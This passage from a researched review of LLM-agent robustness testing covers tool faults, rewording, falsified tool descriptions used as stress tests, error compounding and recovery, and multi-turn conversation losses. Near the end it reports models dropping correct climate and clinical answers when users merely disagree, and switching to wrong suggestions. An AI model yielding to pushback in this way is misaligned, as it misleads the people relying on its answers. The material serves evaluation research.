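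General capability is also a weak guide to robustness. The three most capable models lost less than half as much performance on average as the others, but with ten models the correlation was too weak to rule out chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on the capability index, yet they lost 4.4% and 46.6% respectively on APEX-Agents. Models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were also nearly unrelated.

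Disturbances can also make successful runs use more *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and success rates don't measure this. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, successful runs used 73% more tokens on average under disturbance, and the number of successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median token count of a successful run hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase. An end-state check would pass those runs, but a whole-run specification with a token budget would fail the longest of them.

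For the same model, the researchers compared different edits to the tool descriptions. Rewriting a description, for example by falsely claiming that a tool reads only certain file types, reduced success by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool reduced it by 5.3 points. They reason that a false description raises no error, so the agent gets no signal that anything is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but each figure comes from only 19 altered tasks, so the drops amount to four lost successes and one, respectively.

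They also read the 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after succeeding on the clean task. In 27 of them the model never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and in 13 its first error was to accept a corrupted value and keep using it. Some of the 30 failures may be due to chance, because the model had only one attempt at each version. Even so, the model rarely expressed doubt, which suggests that a tester should include disturbances that come with no sign that anything is wrong.

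### Why tool faults cost so little in another study

Rabanser and colleagues found that tool problems did much less harm. In their tests, technical faults and changed data formats lowered most models' accuracy only slightly, and rewording showed clearer differences between models. The medians below come from the τ-bench page and from Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. Each score is an accuracy ratio, capped at 1.

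| Tasks | Tool faults | Changed formats | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline, 13 agents | 1.00 (0.81–1.00) | 1.00 (0.72–1.00) | 0.93 (0.74–1.00) |
| GAIA, 12 agents | 0.97 (0.77–1.00) | 0.95 (0.67–1.00) | 0.86 (0.60–0.94) |

Much of the disagreement disappears once we look at what the agents actually met. Rabanser and colleagues trigger a fault on 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the program that injects the fault then tries to recover by itself, up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees an error only if all three attempts fail, which happens in

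0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2% of calls. In a run of ten calls, the chance of seeing even one fault is about 19%. An agent that gave up at every error it saw, and was otherwise unaffected, would still score about 0.81. Rewording, by contrast, affects every run from its first message. The faults are also mostly conspicuous, since 90% of those injected are timeouts, server errors, refused connections or rate limits.

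The format changes are mild for a different reason. The system may return "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number", without losing any information. When a parameter has a new name, the test software restores the old name in the agent's call before running it. *AgentPerturb* instead removes or falsifies some of what the agent reads, and its tool edits change documentation, so the two studies barely overlap on tools.

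Zhu and colleagues' results fall on both sides of this divide. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 69.75% of their tasks without faults and 68% with explicit transient faults, much as Rabanser and colleagues' work would suggest. When the explicit fault was permanent, it completed 34.75%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 77% without faults to 49% with explicit transient ones and about 6% with implicit ones. When the prompt warned of possible failures and outlined ways to recover, Claude completed 75.5% of tasks with explicit transient faults but only 27.75% with implicit transient ones. The same model can therefore be robust to tool failure or not on the same tasks, depending on whether the tool reports that it has failed.

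The effect of rewording also depends on the task. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread request does less harm on τ-bench because few sequences of tool calls are valid there, whereas on GAIA the agent may run an entirely different web search. This explanation fits the lower rewording scores on GAIA, although the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways.

### How strong a disturbance is

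Ranking one source of disturbance above another is risky without an agreed unit for the strength of a disturbance. Wang and colleagues tested 24 models and found that accuracy dropped by 20.8% on average, with tool noise generally worse than user noise. On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, for instance, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with user noise and to 0.61 with tool noise.

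That is the reverse of what Rabanser and colleagues found, but Wang and colleagues deliberately made their noise severe. They repeatedly revised the instructions to a noise-generating model so that its output would hurt a strong reference agent as much as possible while leaving the task solvable, then used the same instructions against every model. This kind of search estimates how badly an agent can do, while random faults at a fixed rate estimate how it usually does, provided the rate is realistic. The ranking also varies within Wang and colleagues' results. On VitaBench, their other set of interactive tasks, user noise and tool noise lowered scores by about the same amount.

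In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared two kinds of edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. They tried to match the edits in strength, measured mainly by edit distance in characters. The first kind changes the words that carry the meaning, through paraphrases and synonyms. The second changes the presentation, by reordering sentences, altering the layout or inserting an irrelevant remark. Across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design, edits to the wording changed the agent's answer 19.7 percentage points more often than edits to the presentation, and the difference was in the same direction in 64 of the 68.

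This weakly supports the finding that rewording matters more than format. The gap shrinks to 11.1 points without the Qwen models, and it was about one point on a model held back for a final check, even on the tasks where Zhang and Guo expected it to show. When a second judge rechecked a sample of the decisions, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 combinations. Small Qwen models also wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning, so some of the changed answers may have been correct responses to a changed question. The tasks were mathematics problems and factual questions, and the agent had no database to alter.

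"Rewording" is a broad category. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes 29 types of paraphrase. A score for one of them, such as the abbreviations and sentence fragments that Rabanser and colleagues used, may not apply to the others.

The strength of a disturbance also depends on the agent's training. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of actions in 16 test environments with synonyms or meaningless symbols, but kept full descriptions of what each action did. Models that had not been trained on recorded runs mostly coped. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-3.5's score rose from 46 to 56.4 with one set of new names and 50.5 with the other. The score of AgentLM-14b, which had been trained on recorded runs that used the original names, fell from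 61.2 to 4.4 and 3.1.

The division is not perfect, since GPT-5-mini dropped from 36.2 to 1.25 on the same tasks with one of the two sets. But AgentLM-14b had the best score in that comparison until the names changed. A tester who used only the original names would have ranked it first, and rewording the customer's request would not have changed those names. If an airline expects to update its booking tools, its set of disturbances should include names and formats that were not in the agent's training data.

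## Whether small deviations grow over a run

A disturbance to a single early message can affect the rest of the run, because the agent keeps reading the results of its own response to it. The disturbed run may *drift* from the clean one, sharing fewer and fewer actions with it. Mistakes may also *accumulate*, because the agent bases later steps on something false.

Drift and accumulation can occur separately. A reworded request may lead the agent to discuss seats and meals before it turns to the booking. That run may share few steps with Run A and still put the customer on Thursday's flight. Another agent may misread the booking reference at step 2 and then call the same tools as in Run A, in the same order, but on a stranger's booking.

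One deviation does seem to make another more likely. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of repeated Toolathlon runs that controlled for the model and the task. After a tool call off the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate too. This matters on the per-step view, but it matters on the outcome and whole-run views only if mistakes also accumulate.

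### Multiplying the risk of each step

The usual argument that long tasks are fragile takes one line. If a task needs N steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

Pr(all N steps right) = p^N.

At a per-step success rate of p = 0.99, the success rate of the whole run falls below one half at 69 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that the success rate drops to a given level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent with p = 0.999 reaches one half after 693 steps instead of 69. A gain of less than one percentage point per step can therefore make tasks ten times as long feasible.

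Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, because it assumes that p is constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. In Run D, the agent does correct one. The formula also treats every step as one more chance to fail, but rereading the booking after changing it is an extra step that makes success more likely.

Even N is hard to define. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions that would complete it. In the paper's example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight. An agent that uses 50 actions because it keeps failing at one of them is still doing a short task. If a tester plots failures against steps taken, long runs will look worse partly because failures make runs longer. The paper also describes agents controlling a simulated robot that fail completely on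 three-step tasks, while web agents can handle tasks of similar length, so no single p would fit both.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) found a similar contrast in 23,392 runs of ten open-source models. The average share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Length may not explain all of the fall in software engineering either, because the short tasks include fixing a single function, while the longest include moving a whole program to a new version of its language.

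*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". One of its cases is a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop. This is weaker evidence against independent compounding than it seems, because a small constant risk of collapse would also ruin a few runs and leave most intact.

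A more general formula needs none of these assumptions:

S_N = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N).

S_N is the probability that the run has not failed by step N. The *hazard* λₜ is the probability that it fails at step t, given that it has not failed before. Therefore S_N = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_N). If the hazard is 1 − p at every step, S_N is again p^N. The product formula is always true, but using it to predict S_N requires measuring the hazard.

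That measurement is easy to misread when the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry a 5% risk. The hazard across all runs starts at about 2.6% and falls to about 0.5% by step 50 because most runs on the hard tasks have failed by then, not because the agent has improved.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a rising hazard instead, citing a drop in average accuracy per step from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. But this average includes steps after a first error. If agents build on their errors, accuracy will fall in later steps even if the risk of a first error stays constant.

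### When the cost grows with the square of the length

Researchers in *imitation learning*, where a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations, studied this problem before language-model agents existed. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the usual theory assumes the learner meets similar inputs in training and in use, even though its own actions influence which inputs it meets. They showed that, as a result, the bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

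*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the bound for a task of H steps and an expert that always acts the same way in the same state. If the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε, it loses at most on the order of

min{H, εH²}

in total reward. The square comes from mistakes that never get repaired. Suppose each step off course costs one unit. A mistake at the first step then costs H units, one at the second step costs H − 1, and so on, so the expected cost is at most

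ε·[H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the total loss is about 5 units, and doubling the length raises it to about 20. If the learner needed four steps on average to repair each mistake, the loss would be about 0.4 units over 100 steps and about 0.8 over 200.

Per-step tests that use histories from a run without mistakes leave out how the agent behaves after a mistake, so they cannot show whether its loss is closer to 5 units or 0.4.

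Training can limit how much small deviations grow over a run. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) presents a method for training a policy to perform well in the states it reaches itself, and proves that the policy's mistakes grow only in proportion to the length of the run. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case mistakes grow with the square of the length under any method, even if the learner can consult the expert during training. The results are compatible because the harm a mistake does depends on the environment, and practice at recovering from mistakes helps only where recovery is possible.

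A further result removes the length from the bound altogether. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses learners that minimise *log loss*, the standard training objective for language models, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the expert's action. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state,

D² ≤ 2·ln(|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. D is a distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole runs, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.03, whether runs last ten steps or a thousand. It works because it measures error over the whole run, which leaves no error per step to multiply. However, the guarantee holds only under the conditions of the demonstrations. A disturbance changes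 those conditions, so the bound does not establish robustness.

### A model with repair

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues use a three-state model to show how much repair matters. At any step, a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails irreversibly with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. Run D is contaminated while the customer has a seat on Wednesday's flight. It becomes clean when the agent moves her to Thursday, and would have failed irreversibly if Thursday's flight had sold out first.

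Wang and colleagues set q = 0.03 and b = 0.05. Raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. The table gives results for some values of r in between. Its middle column is r/(r + b), the probability that a repair comes before permanent failure.

| Chance of repair at each step (r) | Mistakes eventually repaired | Runs surviving 100 steps |
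|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.10 | 67% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 64% |

An agent that never repaired its mistakes would have to cut its error rate from 3% to below 0.6% per step to match the bottom row. A modest ability to repair mistakes can therefore help more than a large improvement in accuracy, although the numbers are illustrative and the comparison would change with b. If every mistake became permanent immediately, r would make no difference.

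In the model, a repaired run is also as good as one that never went wrong. This assumption may be too optimistic for a language model, which still has the mistake in its history and reads it again at every later step.

### Errors planted in the history

To find out whether earlier mistakes cause later ones, an experimenter has to control the earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

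Each turn's score depends on whether the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Suppose the model adds 10 to 40 and gets 52, then adds 7 and gets 59. The first update is wrong, but the second counts as correct even though the total should be 57. The score therefore counts only new mistakes, not those carried over from earlier turns.

All but the two smallest models in the main test were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Per-turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, which a constant p cannot explain.

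Accuracy might have fallen because the history grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Adding more errors lowered accuracy further, including in the largest models. The researchers call this effect of past errors *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a history full of errors with more errors.

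Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting older turns helped the other models, but only because this task requires just the latest total. An airline agent without its older turns might have no record of whether it had verified the customer. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results because they sometimes made mistakes while checking.

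This is the clearest evidence that mistakes can cause further mistakes, because the experimenters chose where to insert the errors. It may apply less to current agents, many of which reason before they act. Reasoning through the problem again helps less when a mistake has changed the environment. A model can ignore a wrong total in its history, but a customer mistakenly booked on a Wednesday flight stays on it until the agent changes the booking.

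Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledged that judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective. Nobody planted the errors in these runs either, so the percentages only suggest that the effect occurs outside arithmetic.

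### Mistakes in 2,518 recorded runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic work on a much larger scale, with 2,518 trajectories. Of these, 1,851 record computer use in a text terminal, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. The agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers released a selection of the trajectories as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

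A step counts as an error only if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to a decision that changes the state, so merely reading a file is never an error. The decision must be wrong on the evidence available at the time. It must also lead away from any path that could still solve the task. Taken literally, the last condition would make recovery impossible, but a later step can still offset the error.

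Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the first two scored 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. For software and computer use, the researchers also verified step-by-step labels from existing datasets.

Under this definition, the Wednesday booking in Run D is an error and the harmless swap in Run B is not. The skipped checks in Run C would not count either, because they don't lead away from a Thursday booking. The error rates therefore measure mistakes in completing the task, and the researchers looked for harmful actions in a separate audit.

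In software engineering, the step after a correct step was wrong in 3.0% of cases, and the step after a wrong one in 40.4%. If these two rates applied throughout a run, the share w of wrong steps would settle where

w = 0.030·(1 − w) + 0.404·w,

which gives w ≈ 4.8%. Software runs lasted 28 steps on average. If mistakes were independent and occurred at that overall rate, 0.952²⁸, or about 25% of runs, would contain none. With the clustered rates, a run stays free of mistakes as long as it survives a 3.0% risk at each step, which happens in 0.97²⁸, or about 43% of runs. Clustering concentrates the same number of mistakes in fewer runs.

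The published counts of labelled steps make it possible to check this calculation and repeat it for computer use.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Wrong steps overall, calculated | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Wrong steps overall, counted | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Runs without a wrong step, if independent | 25% | 2% |
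| Runs without a wrong step, if clustered | 43% | 17% |
| Runs without a wrong step, counted | 54% | 55% |

The clustered model estimates the number of runs without a wrong step better than the independent one, but its estimate is still far too low, especially in computer use. Something besides the effect of one step on the next must therefore make some runs better than others. Part of the difference is due to length, since short runs have fewer steps that could go wrong, but more of it is probably due to differences in difficulty.

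### Clusters from hard tasks

Hard tasks can produce clusters of errors even if no mistake causes another. Suppose the steps in a run are independent, and an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step in 92% of its runs and a 50% chance in the other 8%, where the task is too hard for it. About 3.1% of the steps after a correct one will be wrong, compared with about 41% of those after a wrong one, because a wrong step makes it more likely that the task is one of the hard ones. These are almost exactly the rates in software engineering.

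Over 28 steps, this imaginary agent would complete 69% of its runs without an error. Rahman and colleagues counted 54%, which is between that figure and the 43% from the model in which mistakes affect the next step. Both effects may well be present, but we can't tell from the counts how much each contributes.

The Toolathlon analysis is more informative because it controlled for the task, although it measured deviations from the usual path rather than mistakes. Wang and colleagues, whose three-state model relies on recovery, warn that task difficulty may explain part of the association in studies that only observe runs. They cite work on predicting failure that scored well overall, but almost all the comparisons behind that score were between runs of different tasks. When runs of the same task were compared, predictions made early in a run were hardly better than chance. A tester can avoid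 this problem by running each task many times and calculating the two error rates separately for each task.

### How often agents recover

In software engineering tasks, the step after a wrong one is more often right than wrong, so a streak of wrong steps lasts only about 1.7 steps on average. But the agent can take a correct step without repairing the earlier damage. For example, after booking the wrong flight, it may correctly add a bag to the booking but leave the customer on that flight.

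Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered only if it solves the task despite a mistake. By this measure, agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The recovery rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use, although agents made mistakes in almost the same share of runs, 46% and 45%. Agents made a mistake and then failed in about 13% of all software runs and 36% of all computer-use runs. Counting errors per run would not have shown most of that difference.

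The researchers attribute the gap to feedback from the environment. Software tests show an agent whether it has made a mistake and whether its repair worked, while a terminal often gives no comparable signal. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and the researchers describe their recovery results as directional.

Noticing a mistake did not seem to help agents much, so an acknowledgment is poor evidence that the agent has fixed the mistake. In software engineering, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not their reasoning acknowledged the mistake, according to a language model that read the trajectories. In computer use, they recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed the mistake and 16% when they did not.

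Recovery rates also depend on what counts as recovery. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a judge to check whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, later corrected each of its errors on two benchmarks of multi-turn tasks. The model corrected 18.74% of its wrong steps, and corrected every error in only 14.19% of the runs that contained any. This is a stricter measure than solving the task, since a run can succeed with a harmless error uncorrected.

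Feedback also mattered in *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a simulated survival game. Most agents eventually overcame errors that the game reported, though weaker ones often repeated commands until one worked. Agents had more trouble with preparations and final details that nothing prompted them to complete. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that agents coped better with faulty tools when the fault produced an error message.

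Wang and colleagues looked for missed chances to recover in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Some agents responded to signs of trouble, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the faulty information. Because the study included only failed runs, these figures describe how recovery fails and can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds. A language model annotated the trajectories, and no human checked a sample of its annotations.

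### Making recovery part of the definition

Keeping each step's deviation within a limit is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good run. In Rahman and colleagues' collection, 343 runs solved the task despite a mistake, and a strict limit would reject these runs. Another 588 runs failed although the annotators could find no single decisive mistake. The researchers describe these failures as building up gradually, so a limit loose enough to tolerate ordinary variation might accept every step.

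A definition of robustness therefore has to cover what happens after a mistake. The probability of an unacceptable run, which the whole-run view limits to α, has two parts:

Pr(unacceptable) = Pr(mistake)·Pr(no recovery | mistake) + Pr(unacceptable without a mistake).

Here recovery means that the run ends acceptably despite the mistake. An agent can meet the limit by making few mistakes or by repairing most of them. Testers should report how often an agent makes mistakes and how often it recovers, because the software and computer-use agents would have similar mistake rates but very different recovery rates.

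The specification also has to define an acceptable repair. If the airline lets the agent correct a wrong booking, as in the lenient rule for Run D, it should set a limit, such as three steps, because the Thursday flight could sell out during any further step. Irreversible mistakes, such as disclosing a passport number to a stranger, still need an outright ban.

Comparisons of recovery rates between agents can be misleading. If one agent makes mistakes only on the hardest tasks, while another also makes them on easy ones, the first may have the lower recovery rate because its mistakes are harder to repair, even if it solves more tasks overall.

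A fairer test gives both agents the same mistake, much as Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals. The tester can start each run with the customer already booked on Wednesday and the faulty booking in the agent's history, then check whether she ends up on Thursday's flight within the rules. Both agents must also use the same tools, because the mistake is much easier to find when the booking system returns the new travel date than when it returns only "OK".

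## Conversations that have no end state to check

After an agent corrects a wrong booking, the airline's database shows whether the correction worked, but many conversations leave no such record. If a customer asks whether she can get a refund for a trip she can no longer take, the agent answers without changing the database, so the end state is the same whether its advice was right or wrong. Explanations and emotional support pose the same difficulty.

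The outcome view could treat the agent's last answer as the outcome, but the customer may act on an earlier one. If the agent promises her a refund at turn 3 and corrects itself at turn 8, she may have cancelled the trip in between. The tester also can't replay her messages to a second agent, because each message responds to the reply before it.

Several requirements could stand in for an end state. The agent's final answer should not depend on how the customer spreads her request over the conversation. The agent should keep a correct answer when she merely disagrees, but change its answer when she offers good evidence. It should stick to her instructions and its own commitments. The risk of an unacceptable conversation should stay below a limit across the conversations customers are likely to have.

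### The same answer however the request arrives

Suppose a complete request is split into pieces s₁, …, sₘ. An agent meets the first requirement if its final answer is acceptable in every conversation in which the user supplies all the pieces. As a baseline, the tester can use the agent's performance when it receives the complete request in one message.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this kind, which splits complete requests into pieces called *shards*. In one arithmetic problem, a boy wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. The first shard asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards supply the rate, the target and the melting. The right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before it gets the shard about melting will answer three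 hours.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It saw all the shards and revealed at most one per turn, picking the one that best fitted the conversation and rewording it. Nobody told the model under test that the request was incomplete. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of shards.

The researchers prepared 600 requests from six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, arithmetic, describing tables and summarising documents. Fifteen models attempted each request ten times in each of three forms: the original request, all the shards listed in one message, and one shard per turn. This produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

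The models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average when they received the shards in a single list, so splitting the requests had lost little information. When they received one shard per turn, their performance fell by 39% on average, and every model did worse on every task. Average losses ranged from 34% to 50% across models, and strong models lost about as much as weak ones. The scores below, out of 100, compare the original request with one shard per turn.

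| Model | Code | Database | Tool calls | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78 → 66 | 94 → 35 | 95 → 33 | 85 → 70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 → 73 | 93 → 46 | 95 → 63 | 92 → 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 → 68 | 97 → 44 | 98 → 36 | 90 → 64 |

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to models that answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and rely on their own earlier answers. In a smaller test with 31 requests and two models, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as with the whole document, probably because they could translate each part without knowing the rest.

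### Aptitude and unreliability

An average loss of 39% could mean that models become less able in conversation or that they become more erratic. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues calculated two numbers from the ten scores for each request:

aptitude = 90th percentile,
unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude is roughly the model's best-case performance, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst cases. When the original request was split into shards and given one shard per turn, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst conversations for the same request were about 50 points apart. The researchers attribute most of the loss in performance to unreliability.

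This conclusion depends partly on how the measures work. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail. With ten runs per request and the usual percentile interpolation, a model that succeeds in two runs and one that succeeds in eight both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model could therefore drop from eight successes to two with no apparent loss of aptitude, although pass^k would show the drop.

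The study's practical advice is still sound. If a model can solve a request in some conversations, starting again may help. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then pasting the result into a new conversation.

### Newer models and the cause of the loss

The study won an award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) mention concerns about its dated models but consider its conclusions still relevant. A retest in February 2026 supports those conclusions. Models from GPT-5 onward lost up to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, though some lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *TurnWise* (2026), which compares each model with its own single-turn performance, also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over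 several turns.

Repeating information recovers only part of the lost score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original request and 59.1 with one shard per turn. When the user repeated all the earlier shards at every turn, it scored 65.3. A final message that restated everything raised the score to 76.6, but in real use the software could not identify the last message in advance. The model's own earlier answers were still in the conversation, which may explain the remaining gap. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews evidence that models rely too heavily on incorrect earlier turns, and that they can often correct an error once somebody points out where it is.

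Training seems to work better. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used a model's own behaviour on the complete request to teach it how to respond when the same information arrives in pieces. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li et al., 2026) rewarded models for holding back an answer when they lacked information, which raised performance on the lost-in-conversation tests from 62.6% to 75.1%.

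Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the original explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, arguing that the models have the necessary ability but misread what the user wants. The success of self-teaching fits this account, but it fits a simple lack of practice with incomplete requests equally well. The dispute affects how to judge the earlier replies, though not whether a final answer is acceptable. A quick guess is fine when the user wants a rough draft, but an agent should ask a customer about her fare before she cancels her trip.

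*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) trains models to depend less on their own earlier assumptions, but warns that users may trust the steadier final answers more even when those answers are wrong.

### Separating rewording from turns

Splitting a request across several turns changes its wording as well as its timing. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (September 2026) measured the effects of these two changes separately for systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. One of their questions is who married a man who starred in the television series *Marcus Welby, M.D.* In the conversational version, the user first asks who married someone, then adds that the husband starred in something, and finally names the series.

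If W is the score with the whole question, L the score with all the pieces in one list, and T the score with one piece per turn, the total loss is

W − T = (W − L) + (L − T).

W − L is the loss from rewording, and L − T is the further loss from spreading the pieces over turns. Handa and Azad ran 1.5 million simulated conversations, using 750 questions, ten models, seven search methods and a condition without search. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the right answer.

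| Search method | Whole question | Loss from rewording | Loss from turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

A negative loss is a gain. BM25 matches the words of the query directly, so rewording hurts it badly. HippoRAG first has a language model pick out the names in the question, which makes the exact wording matter less. Averaged over all seven search methods, rewording lowered scores by about 5.8 points and spreading the pieces over turns raised them by about 0.6, for a total loss of 5.1 points, or 11.7%. Laban and colleagues instead found that most of the loss came from the turns.

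The small average effect of turns is misleading because it combines harmful and helpful effects. Each turn gives the system another search and another chance to answer, and Handa and Azad score a conversation by its best answer. Even when a system found all the necessary documents in both versions, it scored 11.6 points lower in conversation.

Gemma-4-31B kept nearly all its single-turn performance, losing only 0.7 points on average with search, while OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, the highest-scoring model, lost 5.4. Yet the unreliability of Gemma's answers nearly doubled. A definition based on average score would count Gemma as robust, but one that requires the model to succeed on each question in repeated conversations might not.

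Scoring the best answer also favours the system compared with real use, where a customer who needs advice can't tell which of several answers is right. In both studies, the conversation stops once the system gives a fully correct answer, so neither can detect an agent that gives the right answer and then abandons it.

### Keeping a correct answer under pushback

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a test of up to 33 models on climate science. About 90% of the answers in English were accurate, according to Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026), but even the best models often gave up established facts when a user disagreed (allAfrica, 2026).

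A definition of robustness needs two rates, because an agent that never changed its answers would pass a test that only measured resistance to pushback. Let c₀ be the probability that the agent changes a correct answer when the user merely disagrees, and c₁ the probability that it changes a wrong answer when the user supplies good evidence. A robust agent has a low c₀ and a high c₁. If the two are equal, the agent is responding to the disagreement and ignoring the evidence.

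*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in a test of 17 models on three sets of clinical questions. After declining to choose an answer, models accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%. The researchers call this *blind switching*. Because the models started without an answer, the result does not give c₀ directly, but it suggests that models can be persuaded whether or not the proposed answer is right.

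Reporting only how often a model corrects itself hides this problem. The University of Arizona's *Study* describes tests of seven older models, four of which corrected their errors every time they got a second opportunity. That is reassuring only if the same models keep their correct answers when given the same opportunity. Some of the seven also alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. A tester can detect this inconsistency without knowing whether the statement is true, as in metamorphic testing.

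Separating pushback from evidence is harder. If the refund customer says "But my fare is refundable", the agent should look up the fare before it concedes or insists. If she says "No, I meant the Thursday trip", the agent should accept the correction, because she knows which trip she meant. The tester therefore has to decide in advance what each message should change, and can't rely on its tone to do so.

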